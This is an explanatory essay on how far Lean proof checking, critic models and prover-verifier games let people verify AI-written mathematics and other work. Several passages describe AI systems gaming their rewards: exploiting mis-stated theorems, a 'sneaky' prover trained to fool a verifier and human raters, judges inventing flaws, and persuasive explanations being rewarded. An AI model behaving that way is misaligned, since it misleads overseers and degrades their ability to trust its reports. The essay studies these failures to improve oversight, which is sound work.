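Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It treats a statement as a type of data and a proof as an item of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, the computer only has to confirm that every piece has the right type, much as it might check that a program never adds a number to a name.

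A small program called the *kernel* does this checking, starting from a few logical axioms, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The AI that writes the proof doesn't have to be reliable, because the kernel checks everything it produces. Persuasive wording has no effect, since the kernel ignores comments and a formal proof can't use "it is evident that" as a step. The author also can't leave gaps for readers to fill, so the kernel would reject the proof that divided Weber's mathematicians until someone supplied the missing theorem. It would also reject any obfuscated argument.

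The kernel is itself software, and in July 2026 a programming mistake made it accept an invalid, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), reports that a fix followed within an hour of the bug report. An outdated version of a second, independently written kernel had accepted the same proof because of an unrelated mistake. A third kernel shared the official one's mistake because its author had copied that part of the design. Separate checkers, like separate reviewers, give less protection when they have the same weaknesses.

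Lean's developers have since added kernels that are less likely to fail together. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision, along with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. That proof assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. The developers then had AI translate the kernel into another programming language, so that a fault in one language's tools would be unlikely to affect both versions. Both kernels accepted the Riemann proof, as did several others.

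### Whether the statement says what was meant

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, warns that Lean can establish that a statement has been proved, but not that it is the intended statement. It recommends the strictest checks for unreviewed AI-written proofs, which it groups with malicious code.

Experts could check the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis by reading it, however long the proof was. The statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and specialists in number theory had vetted it. It is that wherever the Riemann zeta function equals zero, apart from at the negative even numbers, the input has real part ½. Volunteers put this statement in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

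Some statements are much harder to read. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, discusses a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The post's writer had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof exists, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

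This kind of evidence can reveal only some mistakes. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena shows a Lean version that omits "positive". Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false and nobody could prove it. But if a mistake makes a statement too easy, the proof passes and looks like a success. An AI system rewarded for proofs that pass will therefore do especially well on statements with such mistakes, whether or not it looks for them.

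### An Erdős problem with a condition missing

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and in late 2025 AI systems began solving some of them in Lean. Problem 124 starts with a set of whole numbers, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each number d in the set, add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether you can make every sufficiently large whole number by adding entries from a list of all the powers of the numbers in the set, using each entry at most once.

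In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved within hours that you can. But the version it proved counted 1 as a power of every number, since d⁰ = 1. For 3, 4 and 7 the list then begins

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

and the problem becomes easy. A known result, Brown's criterion, applies to any such list that starts with 1. If no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1, you can make every positive whole number. Here, for example, the entries before 49 add up to 69. In general, the powers of d below some number x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this up over all the chosen numbers gives

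sum of earlier entries ≥ (x − 1) × (sum of the fractions) ≥ x − 1

so the next entry x is never too large.

The harder version, from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős and colleagues, leaves out the 1s and requires that the chosen numbers have no common factor. The list for 3, 4 and 7 then starts 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and no sum of its entries equals 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. A proof has to show that such gaps eventually stop, which Aristotle had not done.

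The mathematician Terence Tao traced the easy version to Erdős, who had omitted a condition in two of the papers that posed the problem. The formal statement therefore matched a published one, and comparing the two would not have revealed the omission. Noticing it took knowledge of the subject, or at least suspicion of such a short answer to an open question.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. By Xena's count, about 45% came with some Lean code. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. None of the three had machine-checked proofs.

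Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims.

The withdrawals are weak evidence for the value of Lean. They came from one error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code, so the error would probably have been in one of those by chance alone. The better argument is that a sign error that breaks a proof will also stop the formal version from passing, as long as the formal version covers that part.

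Often the code covers less than a reader might assume. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code (13%), the code does not *state* the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Xena still considers impressive. OpenAI never said the code proved more, but someone who heard only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have thought so. That leaves about 250 manuscripts whose code does state the main theorem, roughly a third of the release. For many of these, nobody had systematically done the other checks by mid-November.

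The manuscripts without machine-checked proofs need human readers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant. Only one of those had a formal proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the machine-checked papers first (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). That would have let mathematicians start with the manuscripts whose steps needed the least checking.

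### A checked proof beside an unchecked explanation

Most mathematicians would rather read an ordinary paper than Lean code, and an AI can write both. But the code may prove the theorem in a different way from the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with a simple claim, that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

A chatbot was given a faulty proof and asked to write it in Lean. The proof factored the left side of the inequality as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that neither factor is ever negative in the relevant range. Setting x = 0 exposes the mistake, because the original expression equals 1 and the supposed factorisation equals −1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). This confirmed that the theorem was true, but the submitted argument was still wrong.

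They found larger mismatches between the paper and the code in OpenAI's September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate requires four extra derivatives of a function in the paper but five in the code. Another estimate has a different bound and a different proof in the code. They don't claim the paper is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says the code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

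The Lean check therefore supports the theorem but not necessarily the steps in the written proof that people read. Rewarding an AI's written proof because the accompanying Lean proof passed would be outcome-based supervision, even though a computer had checked every step of the Lean proof.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can reliably translate all mathematical writing into formal language while preserving its meaning. Resolving its ambiguities is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case. The result concerns the general case, and experts can still compare a particular paper with its formal translation.

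### Work that has no proof checker

Most work that people want from AI has no equivalent of the kernel. A non-specialist can still check some of its steps:

| Work | What a non-specialist can check | What usually needs a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Research plan | Whether a cited paper contains the quoted result, and whether the costs add up | Whether the experiment could settle the question, and whether another method would be better |
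| Medical advice | Whether a guideline contains the quoted sentence, and whether a calculation of risk is right | Whether the evidence applies to this patient, and which dangers the advice leaves out |
| Forecast | Whether past events happened as described, and whether the AI counted them correctly | Whether those events are a good comparison, and which possible developments are missing |
| Large program | Whether it passes its tests and gives the right result in a simple case | Whether the tests cover the important cases, and whether the design is sound |

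Suppose an AI recommends a drug that lowers the risk of a stroke from 2% to 1%, and says that doctors must treat 100 people to prevent one stroke. Anyone can check the calculation:

1 ÷ (0.02 − 0.01) = 100

But the patient's own risk may be only 0.2%. If the drug halves that too, doctors must treat 1,000 such people to prevent one stroke. Both calculations are right, and choosing between them takes medical knowledge. (These figures and the ones for forecasts below are invented.)

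Forecasts have a similar weakness. An AI might estimate a 30% chance that a treaty will fail because three of ten similar treaties failed. If it had counted a broader group of 40 treaties, with only the same three failures, the estimate would have been 7.5%. A rater could confirm every entry in either list without learning which list to use. The treaty's outcome would help show which was better, but it may come too late.

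A rater who isn't a specialist can ask what the experiment in a research plan would show if the hypothesis were true, and what it would show if the hypothesis were false. If the answers are the same, the rater can see without any expertise that the experiment is useless as a test of the hypothesis. If they differ, the rater still needs to know whether the predictions are right. A step may also look sensible but contribute little to the project, as in Byrnes's example of the email to a bolt supplier.

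Programs are an intermediate case, because people can state some of what they want formally. Slides from Lean (2026) describe an AI that converted zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided the output is within a size limit. Most people could understand and approve this theorem. However, it doesn't require the compressed file to be any smaller, so a program that did nothing to the data would also satisfy it, much like the do-nothing sorting program in the MONA experiment. This is why it matters that the converted zlib also passed a set of ordinary tests.

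In all four kinds of work, most of the checks that non-specialists can do concern what the AI has written. It is harder for them to judge what is missing and what the AI could have done instead. If raters reward the steps they can check, an AI has good reason to quote accurately and calculate correctly. But their approval of its choice of approach will depend mainly on how it explains that choice, so persuasion is most likely to be rewarded there.

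A developer can make some omissions easier to check by asking the AI to record what it rejects. Suppose it searched for studies of a treatment and excluded 60, giving a factual reason for each, such as "this study included only children". If six of the reasons are false, a rater who checks ten at random has about a 68% chance of finding at least one of them. The rater doesn't need medical training to look up who took part in a study, but still has to trust the AI's choice of search terms and its rules for excluding studies.

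### Training an AI to write for a weaker checker

Another approach is to train the AI to write steps that people can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A small model, the *verifier*, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the *prover*, wrote solutions in one of two roles. A "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover earned reward for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, including the sneaky prover's, and the process repeated.

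Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems. People also judged solutions under time pressure. As training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately.

The first result is encouraging because it suggests that writing for a small model also makes solutions clearer to people. But the second shows that a model can learn to deceive people by being trained to fool a small model. The team could reward the two provers differently because it had the right answers. Without an answer key, a trainer could reward them only for convincing the verifier, which is the goal they share. A model trained only to get right answers also solved more problems, though its solutions were harder to check.

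Later work has mostly changed the form of the game. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025), Hammond and Adam-Day set out a general framework in which a weak verifier questions one or more stronger provers, and tested it on a graph problem and on checking code. Prover-estimator debate is another game of this kind.

Readability remains a problem in advanced mathematics. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts "AI garbage" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of their own favourite problems. Grade-school solutions are short enough that a clear version can help almost anyone. A proof in research mathematics may be hard to read because it is badly written, because its ideas are new, or both. Training for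 clarity would mainly help with the bad writing.

### Giving the rater a critic

Developers can also train a model to point out flaws to the rater. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI did this for code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). To create training examples, people inserted bugs into model-written code and described each bug as if they had found it. The team therefore knew of at least one real flaw in each example. They trained the critic model on people's ratings of its critiques.

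On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. This division of labour works well when checking a reported bug is easier than finding it.

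However, raters judge critiques too, so an AI can learn to make its criticisms sound convincing. Shao and colleagues found a similar problem in the model judge behind DeepSeekMath-V2, which could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. They trained a second judge to check whether the reported flaws were real and used its verdicts to improve the first. By the second judge's own assessment, the average quality of the first judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Comparing critiques with human-written ones, as Wang and colleagues did, is another safeguard.

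Bastounis and colleagues' work shows that a critic can help experts. They told a GPT-6 model that they were concerned about one lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper and asked it to compare the lemma with the code. In under four minutes, the model identified the extra derivative and where to find it in both documents. A model given such a concern may report a nonexistent problem that matches it, but the researchers could look up the passages and confirm the mismatch themselves.

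A rater has nothing to look up when the critic finds no problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of an AI's answers have a serious flaw. The critic reports a problem in 80% of the flawed answers and, by mistake, in 10% of the sound ones. When it reports nothing, the chance that the answer is flawed is

(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 5%

If the AI then learns to write flaws that the critic catches only 30% of the time, this chance rises to about 16%. The rater would see the same empty report in both cases, and would have to test the critic separately on known flaws to find out that it had become less useful.

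### Whom the rater still has to trust

A person who doesn't know Lean can have good reason to believe the Riemann proof, but has to trust the experts who vetted the statement and the people who wrote the checkers. It helps that anyone with the right equipment can repeat the check, and dozens of people did. But the equipment can be hard to get. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check it, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An outsider who wanted a fully independent check would have had to find such a machine elsewhere.

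People also have to decide whether a result is worth having. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 is 35, which is correct but uninteresting. Similarly, Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* describes the logic of the Navier–Stokes solution as flawless but reports a debate about whether it answers the original problem.

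Without a formal proof, trust depends much more on particular people. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the mathematical basis of particle physics. The company withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it. The physicists wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it, and until they released it, other mathematicians could not check any of its steps.

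Someone who asks an AI for medical advice can confirm the quotations and redo the sums, but to judge whether the evidence is relevant and complete, they need a doctor or a critic tested on similar cases. The doctor may also have only the AI's summary of the evidence. In that case, a second opinion is much more useful if the doctor runs a separate search before reading the AI's steps.
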